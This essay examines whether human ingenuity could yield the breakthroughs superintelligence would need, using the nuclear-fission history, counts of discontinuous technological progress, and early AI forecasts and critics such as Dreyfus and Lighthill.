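# Could human ingenuity produce the breakthroughs needed for superintelligence?

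## The claim, the opposing view and the terms they use

Superintelligence is a hypothetical machine that far exceeds the best humans in practically every intellectual field. Much of the debate over whether anyone will build one concerns discoveries that researchers have not yet made. The cannot-be-ruled-out argument is that people should treat superintelligence as a live possibility because no known law or evidence excludes the discoveries it may still require. The opposing too-distant-to-forecast view is that science understands human intelligence so poorly that no forecast of a machine equal to it deserves weight.

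The two sides often misunderstand each other because they use the same words for different things. The sentence "superintelligence is possible" can mean at least four things.

### Human-level AI, superintelligence and breakthroughs

Human-level AI, which many authors call artificial general intelligence or AGI, is a machine that can do roughly all the intellectual work a typical skilled person can do. An office manager, for example, might keep the accounts, answer a difficult letter, learn a new booking system from its manual and plan the move to another building. A pocket calculator can do one small part of this work better than she can, but a human-level AI could do all of it, including tasks nobody foresaw.

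*Pathways to AGI* (2026) compares how companies define AGI. Microsoft's definition requires an AI to match human performance at all tasks, Google's requires this only for "most cognitive tasks", and OpenAI's requires systems to outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". A machine that did most paid work better than people but failed at a tenth of what people can do would meet OpenAI's definition but not Microsoft's. Expert surveys commonly use the term "high-level machine intelligence", which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes as a system able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human.

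"Typical human" is also disputed. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that people differ too much in education, culture and access to tools to give a fixed reference point, and that human skill suits only a narrow range of tasks. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) likewise argues that a standard based on humans can't measure anything truly general. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) instead tries to make the human standard exact. It uses tests adapted from psychology to compare machines with a well-educated adult in ten domains, such as reasoning, memory and perception. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and its successor GPT-5 scored 57%, with a conspicuous weakness in long-term memory; newer systems have since replaced both. The critics have a point if the aim is a theory of generality, but the dispute over breakthroughs needs only a rough comparison with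 people, since such a machine would take over people's work.

A superintelligence would be far better than the best people in nearly every field. It would be as far ahead of a country's leading heart surgeon in surgery, and its leading tax lawyer in tax, as a teacher is ahead of a promising student. An AI that only matched the top professionals in every field would be well beyond human-level AI but not superintelligent. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) set a higher bar by comparing the machine with large organizations of humans. They add that even such a system would not be omnipotent.

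The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that President Trump had signed an executive order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". According to the Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI*, federal agencies must use the new term in their correspondence, websites and reports, while companies and US statutes can keep the old one. The president's science adviser has 60 days to propose a legal definition. A US government document from late 2026 may therefore call an ordinary chatbot "super intelligence", but this usage has no bearing on whether the hypothetical machine is possible.

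A breakthrough is a discovery that provides a capability existing methods could not reach through more effort or computing power alone. The telegraph, for example, could send a message across a continent in a minute, while more riders and fresher horses could only have taken a few days off a letter's journey.

Much progress in AI comes from gradual improvements to existing methods. Genewein and colleagues report that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in image recognition has fallen about threefold a year. They credit this largely to the combined effect of many small changes, and only in small part to breakthroughs like the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. They also don't assume that superintelligence requires a new idea, since "paradigm shifts" are only one of the four routes to it that they describe. The others are scaling (more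 computing power, data and parameters with broadly the same method), large collectives of AI systems, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same.

### Four claims inside one sentence

A person who says that superintelligence is possible may be making any of these claims:

1. Superintelligence is physically possible: some arrangement of matter would have it.
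2. Human researchers are able to reach it.
3. They could reach it by a given date, say 2040.
4. They probably will reach it by that date.

Each claim implies the ones above it but not the ones below. Radios were physically possible long before humans existed, but chimpanzees could not have built one, so the fact that something is physically possible does not mean a particular species can do it. Nor does being able to do something mean it will be done by a given date. Engineers may well be able to dig a rail tunnel under the Atlantic, but hardly anyone expects them to finish one by 2040.

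Evidence against one claim may not count against the others. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that AGI is impossible because nobody can perfectly model the human neurocognitive system. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, a reply to their book, argues that they show at most that AGI is practically impossible with current mathematical techniques. If the reply is right, their argument concerns what researchers can do with current tools, not whether AGI is physically possible.

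Objectors do not all dispute the same claim. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) classifies "Superintelligence is Impossible" as a technical objection, and "Too Far" and "No Obvious Path to Get to AGI from Current AI" as objections about priorities. Yampolskiy is not neutral, since he likens scepticism about AI risk to climate change denial, but his taxonomy is useful whichever side one takes.

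### The cannot-be-ruled-out argument

In premise form, the argument runs as follows:

1. Human brains are physical systems, and they produce general intelligence.
2. No known law of nature makes the brain the ceiling on intelligence.
3. Discoveries often arrive unannounced, so the lack of a known route today does not show that nobody will find one.
4. Therefore nobody can exclude that researchers will succeed.

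The argument uses the brain as an existence proof, an example that shows something is possible. The brain shows that a physical system can have general intelligence, but only at the human level, so the argument needs a separate premise about how far intelligence can exceed that level. It also needs a premise about whether people can discover how to build such intelligence, because evolution produced the brain without researchers.

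In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell challenges the idea that intelligence has a ceiling at the human level by asking what evidence anyone could have that no physically possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain. The article also contains his much-quoted warning against betting on the failure of human ingenuity.

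Cato Unbound's *Predictions Aren't Very Reliable, Including About AI* (2018) states the premise about discovery in arguing that human-level AI needs both hardware and a program. The hardware, a computer about as powerful as a brain, should arrive within a few decades if it keeps improving at its current rate. But nobody knows whether the program can be written, so it could come next week, next century or never. The essay gives the example of the board game Go, where the consensus in the field was that a program was at least five to ten years from beating a human champion, before AlphaGo proved to be the strongest player in the world.

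That list includes "never", and the argument's conclusion allows for it. Nobody can exclude an event without knowing that its probability is zero, but the event is likely only if its probability is above one half. An event with a probability anywhere from one in a billion to one half is therefore "not excluded" without being "likely".

"So we should prepare" is a further inference with premises of its own. Let *p* be the probability of the event, *L* the loss that an unprepared world would suffer, *r* the share of that loss which preparation would avert, and *C* the cost of preparing. On average, preparation pays when

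*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*.

In this inequality, the cannot-be-ruled-out argument contributes only the claim that nobody knows *p* to be zero. If preparation would halve the loss, it is worth giving up as much as a two-hundredth of *L* to prepare when *p* is one in a hundred, but only a two-billionth when *p* is one in a billion. An argument for preparing therefore also has to address the size of *p*, the stakes, and whether anything useful can be done now.

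Russell argues that when to start work on a danger depends on how long a solution takes as well as on when the danger arrives. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to begin. His example assumes that the asteroid is coming, so it bears on when to act against a known danger but doesn't help estimate *p*. In their abstract, Genewein and colleagues write that "it cannot be ruled out" that AI progress might continue to accelerate, and within a few sentences they call for a worldwide, interdisciplinary effort to prepare for the changes that would follow.

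The roboticist Alan Winfield objects to this step in *We should not be privileging the singularity hypothesis* (2014). He asks the reader to consider that somebody might invent faster-than-light travel in the next hundred years, and then to listen to a series of nightmare scenarios about its misuse. By the end, the listener wants to forget climate change and stop all research on faster-than-light travel. Winfield calls this mistake "privileging the hypothesis", which means singling out one of a great many possibilities for attention without evidence to justify it. His objection is compatible with all four lines of the cannot-be-ruled-out argument.

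### The too-distant-to-forecast view

The opposing view also goes into premises:

1. To build a machine equal to human intelligence, engineers must first understand how intelligence works.
2. That understanding is remote.
3. Without it, a forecaster has nothing to work from: no design, no list of remaining steps and no rate at which anyone is completing them.
4. Therefore no forecast of human-level AI deserves weight, and a forecast of superintelligence deserves still less.

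The worry behind the opening premise is as old as the field. Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-making foundation, quotes a history in which the earliest AI researchers wonder how to make a machine think like a human when nobody knows how humans think. Most of them expected to solve this problem within years. Paul Allen later proposed a mechanism for the second premise, the "complexity brake", claiming that understanding a natural system such as the brain gets harder the deeper one goes.

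Luciano Floridi's *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L* (2015) gives perhaps the clearest statement of the whole position. He writes that true AI is "not logically impossible but it is utterly implausible". He argues that nobody knows how to begin engineering it, partly because science can explain so little about the human brain and the intelligence it produces.

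Floridi also argues that "could" can describe possibilities nobody has reason to take seriously. A man who already feels unwell can say that he could be sick tomorrow. He can also say that he could be a butterfly dreaming that it is a human being. Neither statement contains a contradiction, but his symptoms give us a reason to take only the first seriously. Floridi thinks superintelligence is like the butterfly example. He accepts that the idea contains no contradiction, but denies that this makes it a "live possibility" worth worrying about.

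Floridi's conclusion is stronger than the four lines above support by themselves. Calling superintelligence implausible is itself a kind of forecast, so someone who holds only that forecasts deserve no weight has no grounds for doing so. Floridi reaches his conclusion by treating the fact that no one knows how to begin as evidence against success.

### Where the positions collide and where they agree

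The two views disagree about whether the breakthroughs would come with warning. If engineers must understand intelligence before they can build it, and that understanding accumulates slowly and in public, people would see success coming long in advance. The lack of a known route today would then be useful evidence about the next decade or two. If discoveries arrive without warning, it is weak evidence. Someone who argues that the breakthroughs cannot be ruled out can accept that building intelligence requires understanding it, provided that understanding might come suddenly, but cannot accept that anyone knows it to be far off.

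The two sides disagree less about when human-level AI might arrive than the tone of the debate suggests, since both can accept that nobody knows. Taken strictly, the view that it is too distant to forecast even supports the other side's conclusion that success can't be ruled out, because if no forecast of human-level AI deserves weight, neither does the forecast that it will never come. The sides disagree about how to respond to this uncertainty. One holds that an open possibility with large consequences deserves attention until someone rules it out. The other holds that a possibility no evidence supports deserves none, and that attention should go to present problems, which for Floridi include poverty, environmental disasters and the misuse of ordinary digital technology.

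Much of the confusion comes from treating "nobody can forecast superintelligence" and "superintelligence is far off" as the same claim. The second is a forecast, because it gives a low probability to every early date. Seismologists cannot name the year of the next great earthquake on a given fault, but that does not mean it is a century away. Yampolskiy makes a related complaint about the "Too Far" objection, whose proponents put superintelligence hundreds or thousands of years away. He replies that they ignore the non-zero possibility of an earlier arrival.

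A sceptic can consistently say that human-level AI is at least fifty years away and decline to guess how much longer it will take. But the sceptic then needs separate evidence for the fifty-year minimum, because not knowing when human-level AI will arrive is not evidence for it.

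## The nuclear precedent: Rutherford and Szilard, 1933–1942

The usual historical example of an expert wrongly ruling out a breakthrough comes from nuclear physics. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting power from it. Nine years later a team in Chicago ran the first nuclear reactor. Stuart Russell has used the story since 2014, and in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016) he writes that the physicist Leo Szilard invented the nuclear chain reaction the day after Rutherford spoke. The events went more slowly than that, and some of them support the other side of the argument.

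### From the remark to the reactor

On 11 September 1933, Rutherford told a meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science in Leicester that bombarding atoms with protons was "a very poor and inefficient way of producing energy". He said that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine". Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on a physics blog, reprints the next day's Times report of the speech.

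Szilard, a Hungarian who had fled Germany that spring, was living in London. As he recalled in *Reminiscences* (1968), he read about the speech in the newspapers and was still pondering it when he stopped for a red light at Southampton Row. As he crossed the street, it occurred to him that some element might split when it absorbed a neutron and give off two neutrons. A large enough mass of that element could sustain a chain reaction, since each new neutron could split another nucleus. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron only the year before. Neutrons carry no charge, so nuclei do not repel them as they repel protons. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* dates the idea to 12 September, although the historian Alex Wellerstein notes on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog that the exact timing is disputed.

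Szilard did not know which element would behave this way, or whether any would. He first suspected beryllium, because the published atomic masses implied that its nucleus had enough energy to fall apart. But the published mass of helium was wrong, and beryllium turned out to be stable. In March 1934 he began applying for patents, and he assigned the one on chain reactions to the British Admiralty so that it would stay secret. He also wanted to pay someone to test all 92 elements, but the chemist Chaim Weizmann tried and failed to raise the £2,000 this would cost. In 1938, by then in the United States, Szilard spent two weeks on indium, whose odd radioactivity had looked promising, and found an ordinary explanation. On 21 December he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he could not make the process work.

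That same week in Berlin, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann were showing that uranium bombarded with neutrons produces barium, an element a little over half as heavy. The physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon explained that the uranium nucleus had split in two, a process they named fission. Hahn and Strassmann had been trying to identify what they took for new heavy elements and near neighbours of uranium, and were not looking for a source of power.

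Szilard heard the news in January 1939 and immediately realized that the fragments should have excess neutrons. On 26 January he telegraphed the Admiralty to keep the patent after all. Enrico Fermi, the leading experimenter on neutrons, had independently thought of a chain reaction, but he dismissed Szilard's worries about it with "Nuts!" When Szilard and the physicist Isidor Rabi asked him to explain, he called it a remote possibility, perhaps 10 per cent. Rabi replied that 10 per cent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it". In terms of the inequality for when preparation is worthwhile, Rabi was considering *p* × *L*, where Fermi had considered only *p*.

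On 3 March 1939 Szilard and Walter Zinn ran the test in one afternoon at Columbia University, using a gram of radium that Szilard had rented with $2,000 borrowed from a friend. Gamma rays from the radium knocked slow neutrons out of a block of beryllium, and these neutrons struck uranium. A detector picked up fast neutrons, which must have come from fission.

Building a reactor took much longer. Fermi and Szilard first tried uranium in water and believed it would work. George Placzek then pointed out that the water absorbed too many neutrons, and that with less water the uranium would absorb too many without splitting. Szilard's calculations that July favoured graphite instead, and the Chicago reactor of 2 December 1942 used it. The American Nuclear Society's remark that Szilard's concept worked the first time anyone tried it leaves out the earlier failures with beryllium, indium and water.

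### What Rutherford meant

Rutherford had reason to discourage enthusiasts. After his Cambridge laboratory split the atom with protons in 1932, one newspaper reported, supposedly on his authority, that mankind's electrical power might multiply 160 times. New Zealand Geographic's *The importance of being Ernest* quotes the article and suggests he would probably have preferred a more sober outlet.

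Backreaction defends Rutherford's moonshine remark as perfectly reasonable in context. He was discussing proton beams, which consume far more energy than their few successful collisions release, so on this reading he was right and still would be today.

Not all the surviving versions of Rutherford's remarks support such a narrow reading. In Nature's summary, he warns "those who look for sources of power in atomic transmutations", with no mention of beams. In A. S. Eve's biography, which the editors of Szilard's memoir quote in a note, he says of controlling atomic energy on a commercial scale that "we are not likely ever to be able to do so". In a milder version from the Calgary Daily Herald, available second-hand on the quotations page *Ernest Rutherford*, he says the knowledge might be of practical value some day, "but there is no indication of it yet". Rutherford was correct on the narrow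 reading and cautious in the Calgary version. He was plainly wrong only if he said "ever", as Eve reports.

The historian John Jenkin explains Rutherford's remark differently. According to Backreaction, he argues that Rutherford knew neutrons might release the energy and adopted "a quite deliberate policy" of hiding the prospect because he feared a new weapon. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* likewise says that Rutherford understood the nucleus's reserves of energy and feared their release before people had learned to live in peace. Jenkin's thesis is difficult to test, because Rutherford would have said much the same in public if he had not held this belief. If Jenkin is right, the remark was never a forecast, so it cannot be an example of a failed expert forecast. It would instead be a reason to distrust public denials from people who fear what they are denying.

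### How a chain reaction grows

Suppose that one uranium nucleus splits and its neutrons cause two more to split. Those two cause four, the four cause eight, and the eightieth doubling brings the number to

2⁸⁰ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴ nuclei.

After eighty doublings, the splitting nuclei would together weigh roughly half a kilogram, since 235 grams of uranium-235 contain about 6 × 10²³ nuclei. After forty, they would weigh less than a billionth of a gram. Each doubling in a bomb takes around a hundred-millionth of a second, so all eighty take less than a millionth of a second.

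The figure of two is only an illustration, because some neutrons escape through the surface and nuclei absorb others without splitting. Let *k* be the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. Over eighty steps, the number of fissions per step grows about 2,000 times if *k* is 1.1 and shrinks to about one part in 4,600 if *k* is 0.9. A reactor holds *k* at 1. A larger lump of uranium loses a smaller share of its neutrons through the surface, so *k* passes 1 only above a certain mass, called the critical mass.

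Writers on AI sometimes use this threshold as a model of sudden progress. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, points out that they are comparing AI to a single pile of uranium going from inert to highly reactive, which is different from the jump in the power of explosives between 1940 and 1945. How long a missing discovery takes to arrive is a third question, and the doubling calculation doesn't help answer it.

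### Which side the history helps

Szilard had his idea within about a day of the speech, but the discovery it needed came five years and three months later. In the meantime he held a secret patent for a device that would not have worked. In the patent's main example, as Wellerstein explains, a carbon nucleus absorbs two neutrons stuck together and releases one, which a beryllium nucleus absorbs, releasing another pair. Each reaction leads to only one more, so the chain never grows. Szilard also proposed a branching version, in which beryllium absorbs one neutron and releases two, but that reaction uses up energy. Wellerstein concludes that it was reasonable to dismiss the scheme in 1934.

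Gene, a commenter on the post, thinks this is unfair to Szilard. An early draft of the application named uranium and thorium as elements that might sustain a chain reaction, and the faulty published masses made beryllium look better than it was. Wellerstein answers that Gene is picking out the correct guesses from a much larger number of wrong ones, and that Szilard named uranium for the wrong reason. Wellerstein has the stronger argument. Szilard did not predict fission, though he deserves credit for knowing what to do with it once it was discovered.

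That failure supports the argument that such breakthroughs cannot be ruled out. The man who had thought hardest about the chain reaction gave up on it in the same week that chemists found the reaction he needed, so the lack of a known route was a poor guide even to the following month. The discovery could have been made years earlier with existing equipment. Fermi had split uranium in 1934 but mistook the fragments for new heavy elements, and Hahn, Strassmann and Meitner spent years making the same mistake. Szilard might have caught it if he had had Weizmann's £2,000. *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, dates most physicists' belief that nuclear weapons were possible to about 1939, six years before the weapons were used.

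Skeptics can point out that Szilard's success did not depend on ingenuity alone. If splitting uranium nuclei released too few neutrons, his idea would have required an element that does not exist. He could also state the property he needed in one sentence, and he had only 92 elements to consider. Once he had the equipment and a neutron source, testing uranium took an afternoon. Floridi's complaint about AI, that nobody knows how to begin, would not have applied to Szilard, who knew how to begin but could not find anyone to fund the search.

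Almost nobody foresaw fission. Wellerstein names one exception, the chemist Ida Noddack, who suggested in 1934 that uranium bombarded with neutrons might break into large fragments. There was more warning of the reactor, which followed almost four years of recognisable steps after Hahn and Strassmann found fission. The public learned of the early steps only because Szilard's attempt at secrecy failed. He wanted to keep the neutron measurements of March 1939 secret from Germany, and Fermi reluctantly agreed, but Columbia published them after Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published the same result.

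### Wrong denials and broken promises

People usually list Rutherford's remark with other famous denials, two of which are about flight. In 1901 the astronomer Simon Newcomb wrote that building an aircraft able to carry one man from place to place at will would require discovering some new metal or some new force. That same year Wilbur Wright, discouraged by his gliders, told his brother Orville that men would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in December 1903. Wright's error is more telling than Newcomb's because hardly anyone at the time knew more about flight. Newcomb mistakenly thought that flight needed a breakthrough in materials or physics, when existing metals and a petrol engine were enough.

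Fusion power is the standard counterexample. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that researchers would learn to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. More than seventy years later, no power station runs on fusion. In 2022 an American laboratory got more energy out of a fuel pellet than its lasers had delivered to it, though far less than the lasers had drawn from the grid. Fusion has an existence proof in the Sun, a well-developed theory and decades of government funding, yet Bhabha's forecast failed. AI researchers have a similar existence proof in the brain, but they cannot use it to predict when they will succeed.

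Lists of wrong denials are a biased sample, because people retell the denials that events refuted, especially within days, and forget the ones that held up. If experts dismissed a hundred proposals and five succeeded within ten years, the experts would have been right 95 times, but a list of wrong denials would include only the five errors. Collecting only promised breakthroughs that never came creates the opposite bias. Rutherford, Newcomb and Wright show that confident experts can be badly wrong about what is coming. This is enough to refute a claim of certainty, but it doesn't show how often such experts are wrong.

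### Counting sudden jumps

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) tried to count abrupt technological advances rather than rely on anecdotes. The researchers looked for past technologies that might have advanced abruptly and examined 38 trends, using historical figures for measures such as the height of the tallest building or the speed of a message across the Atlantic. They measured each advance in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if a measure had been rising by two units a year and then went from 600 to 800 in five years, it had made a hundred years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years. They recorded jumps of more than ten years, called those of a hundred or more "large", and used their own judgement to decide which were "robust", meaning clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

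| Kind of jump | Number found | Trends with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10 years | 88 | 20 |
| Large (100 years or more) | 39 | 15 |
| Robust | 20 | 16 |
| Large and robust | 14 | 12 |

Ten events account for the 14 jumps in the last row. Averaged across trends, large and robust jumps occurred about once every thousand years. That rate is probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps. It gathered about ninety candidates, many from the public through questions on Facebook and Quora (AI Impacts, 2019). The group calls its result a loose upper bound and expects the data to contain many minor errors.

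Nuclear weapons are among the ten. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that the jump in explosive power per kilogram equaled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, but finds no clear gain in explosive power per dollar. Grace (2020) suggests several possible reasons for the jump: a new physical phenomenon, spending of around $23 billion in 2018 dollars, the threshold in the chain reaction, and physicists not understanding the possibility until it was already worth pursuing on a huge scale.

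Her list also includes high-temperature superconductors. Physicists took the standard theory of superconductivity, published in 1957, to rule out superconductors above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at roughly that temperature, and a year later another did so above 90 kelvin. This may be a better precedent than Rutherford's remark for the argument that the breakthroughs needed for superintelligence cannot be ruled out, because the objection came from an accepted theory and still failed.

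Most of the other large jumps did not depend on a new discovery about nature. The Great Eastern, a ship launched in 1858, was about five times as heavy as any before it, and as far as Grace can tell, it was built because its designer thought it would be good. Aircraft did not produce a jump in the speed of Atlantic crossings until 1919, sixteen years after the Wrights' first flight, when they could finally fly far enough to cross the ocean. Penicillin, by contrast, was a breakthrough by any definition, but it produced no jump of even ten years in reducing American deaths from syphilis.

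The study therefore gives a rough upper limit on how often a measure of performance jumps, not on how often researchers make a discovery they lack. Estimating the second rate would require a list of discoveries that people were seeking at some past date, including the ones they failed to make. Forecasters have since built statistical models of how long such discoveries take. A list from 1955 would have included controlled fusion, but one from 1934 might easily have left out the nuclear chain reaction, since almost nobody except Szilard was looking for it.

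## Early confidence in machine intelligence and its first critics, 1950–1990

Machine intelligence was among the discoveries people were seeking in 1955. That August, four American researchers proposed spending a summer on it, and by 1967 leading members of the new field were predicting success in twenty or thirty years. Their deadlines passed without human-level AI.

### What the founders expected

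Turing (1950) made the earliest and most carefully argued of the forecasts in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years, computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes.

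Turing estimated what this would take. He guessed that 10⁹ binary digits of storage would be enough, and he noted that electronic components were already about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. That left the program. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working for fifty years would produce

60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁹ digits,

provided they threw nothing away. Turing wanted a faster method. He suggested writing a simple program that could learn, as a child does, and then teaching it. He expected that the teacher would often have little idea what was going on inside the machine.

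By 2000 an ordinary home computer had far more storage than Turing thought necessary, but no program could play the imitation game to his standard. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human in 73 per cent of five-minute tests, about 25 years later than Turing had predicted. Turing had admitted he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" for his view.

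In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues proposed a two-month study by ten men, based on the conjecture that people can describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They thought that the computers of the day might be too small and slow for many of the brain's higher functions, but that the main obstacle was that nobody knew how to write programs that made full use of them. They expected a significant advance on one or more problems, but gave no date for human-level AI.

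In 1957 Herbert Simon, who had built some of the first reasoning programs with Allen Newell, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. A computer did not beat the world chess champion until 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation.

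### Good's ultraintelligent machine

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), a paper often dated to 1965, the statistician I. J. Good looked beyond human-level AI to a machine that would far surpass any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he argued that such a machine could design better machines than people can. The result would be an "intelligence explosion", and the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make (quoted in MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*).

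If Good is right, human ingenuity has to supply only the breakthroughs that lead to the first such machine. But his argument does not show how fast the intelligence explosion would be. A machine that designs machines better than any human can will improve itself quickly only if each improvement is not much harder to find than the one before. Nobody could test this until AI systems began to do AI research in the 2020s.

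In 1951, Turing said that once machine thinking had started, it would not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). In his 1950 paper, he had compared most minds to a pile of uranium below the critical size, because an idea from outside sets off, on average, less than one further idea. He asked whether a machine could be "supercritical". He described the comparison as a recitation "tending to produce belief" rather than an argument.

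In his abstract, Good also accepted a premise that sceptics now use against such forecasts: designing an ultraintelligent machine requires understanding more about the human brain, human thought, or both. He devoted much of the paper to a theory of how groups of neurons work together, and expected the first such machine to use vast artificial neural circuitry. He nonetheless judged it "more probable than not" that someone would build one within the twentieth century. SuperintelligenceRecord, a site that tracks such predictions, lists this forecast as incorrect on its page *I. J. Good*.

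### Search and the combinatorial explosion

Simon's optimism rested on a method in which a program represents a situation in symbols, applies rules that turn one situation into another, and searches for a series of steps that leads to the goal. In 1956 Newell and Simon's Logic Theorist proved theorems in logic this way. The method seemed to apply to almost anything, since moving a chess piece, rearranging an equation and loading a lorry are all steps from one situation to another. Newell and Simon named their next program the General Problem Solver.

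The difficulty is the number of possible steps. A chess position offers about 35 legal moves on average. A program that looks one half-move ahead (a move by one player) has 35 possibilities to consider, and with each further half-move the number grows 35-fold:

- 35⁶ ≈ 1.8 billion lines of play at six half-moves
- 35¹⁰ ≈ 2.8 × 10¹⁵ lines at ten half-moves

McCarthy (2007) writes in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* that beating a world chess champion mainly by brute force takes about 200 million positions a second. A machine that checked lines at that rate would take nine seconds to search six half-moves ahead, but about 160 days to search ten. A machine a thousand times faster could search just under two half-moves further in the same time. This growth in the number of lines is called the combinatorial explosion.

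A better method can help more than a faster machine. With alpha-beta pruning, once a program finds a reply strong enough to show that a move is bad, it stops examining other replies to that move. In the best case, this cuts the number of lines examined in a search ten half-moves deep to about 2 × 35⁵, or 105 million, without changing the answer. The work still grows exponentially, though more slowly, multiplying by 35 with every two further half-moves.

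Chess is also an easy case, because its rules are few and fixed. An everyday problem may draw on anything a person knows. A program can choose three facts from 100 in about 160,000 ways, and three from 10,000 in about 170 billion ways. Programs that impressed people in small artificial worlds therefore tended to fail outside them.

### Dreyfus and the tree that does not reach the moon

The RAND Corporation, a research organisation where Newell and Simon worked on AI, hired the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus to evaluate their research. According to Brey (2001), Dreyfus concluded that their work had shown computers could solve specific problems but had given no insight into intelligence itself.

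In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), Dreyfus traced the field's confidence to its early successes and a belief that intelligent activities differ only in how complex they are. If that belief is true, each success is a step towards the rest, but Dreyfus thought it was false. He compared the field's researchers to alchemists, who had distilled mercury from what looked like dirt but were no closer to turning lead into gold. In his later book *What Computers Can't Do*, he remarked that by the same reasoning, the first man to climb a tree could have claimed progress towards the moon.

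Dreyfus's other objection was that human skill is not a matter of following rules. A strong chess player notices that something is wrong on the king's side, and only then starts to count out moves. Dreyfus held that the player had not used a rule to find the problem, and that if a programmer wrote one, it would need further rules about when to apply it. He sorted intelligent activity into four kinds and argued that programmers could handle only two, which included simple games with exact rules. The other two, in which he included chess and ordinary conversation, would have to wait for an entirely different sort of computer. He said the only existing prototype of such a computer was the little-understood human brain.

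Turing had answered a version of this argument fifteen years earlier. He agreed that nobody can write rules of conduct for every situation, and gave the example of a traffic light that shows red and green together. But he distinguished rules that people consciously follow from laws that describe how their bodies behave, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". Someone who follows no rulebook may still behave according to laws that a machine could imitate. He added that such laws can be very hard to find by observation. He had written a small program that turned one sixteen-figure number into another, and he defied anyone to predict its next output from the earlier ones.

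Turing's answer defends the possibility of machine intelligence, but it doesn't help a programmer who has to write the rules down. Turing proposed teaching a machine rather than programming every detail, and so accepted much of what Dreyfus later argued about the difficulty of writing those rules.

Newell and Simon, two of the researchers whom Dreyfus criticised, attacked his paper vigorously. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, mocked him for suggesting that a computer-controlled arm could not move fast enough to play ping-pong. In a chapter headed "Liars?", Papert addressed the charge that Simon had hidden unexpected difficulties. Dreyfus lost a game of chess to Mac Hack, an MIT program, in 1967, which delighted researchers in the field.

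The defeat embarrassed Dreyfus, and by 1997 he was clearly wrong to have put chess beyond ordinary digital computers. His broader point survived, because chess programs won by searching enormous numbers of positions and their success did not carry over to conversation. McCarthy later summarized Dreyfus as saying that AI is impossible, but this overstates the 1965 paper, which called the brain a prototype for a new sort of computer and so implied that AI needed a breakthrough.

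### The Lighthill report

By 1972 Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more requests to fund AI, and it asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician, for an outsider's opinion. He spent two months on his survey, which the council published with replies in the volume known as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

Lighthill found that most researchers in the field were disappointed with its first twenty-five years, and he named the combinatorial explosion as a general cause. Programs succeeded only when programmers had built in a great deal of human knowledge about a narrow subject. After about twenty-five years of work, the best chess programs played like county club players, and their skill came more from human knowledge of how to judge a position than from the machine. A general-purpose program seemed "as remote as ever". Yet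 respected scientists were writing to him that an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000.

He agreed that general systems able to learn and to handle a large body of knowledge were unrealistic in the twentieth century, and he refused to speculate about anything later. He was right about the general systems but less accurate about particular tasks. He thought machine recognition of handwriting was "completely out of reach", but in the 1990s American banks used neural networks, which learn from examples, to read handwritten cheques.

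Lighthill's report damaged British AI for almost a decade. In his reply, the psychologist Stuart Sutherland objected to how Lighthill had divided the subject. Lighthill approved of practical automation and of computer models of the brain, but treated everything between them as a bridge whose value lay in what it contributed to those two. Sutherland argued that this middle part was basic research with its own aim of finding out what mechanisms can produce intelligent behaviour.

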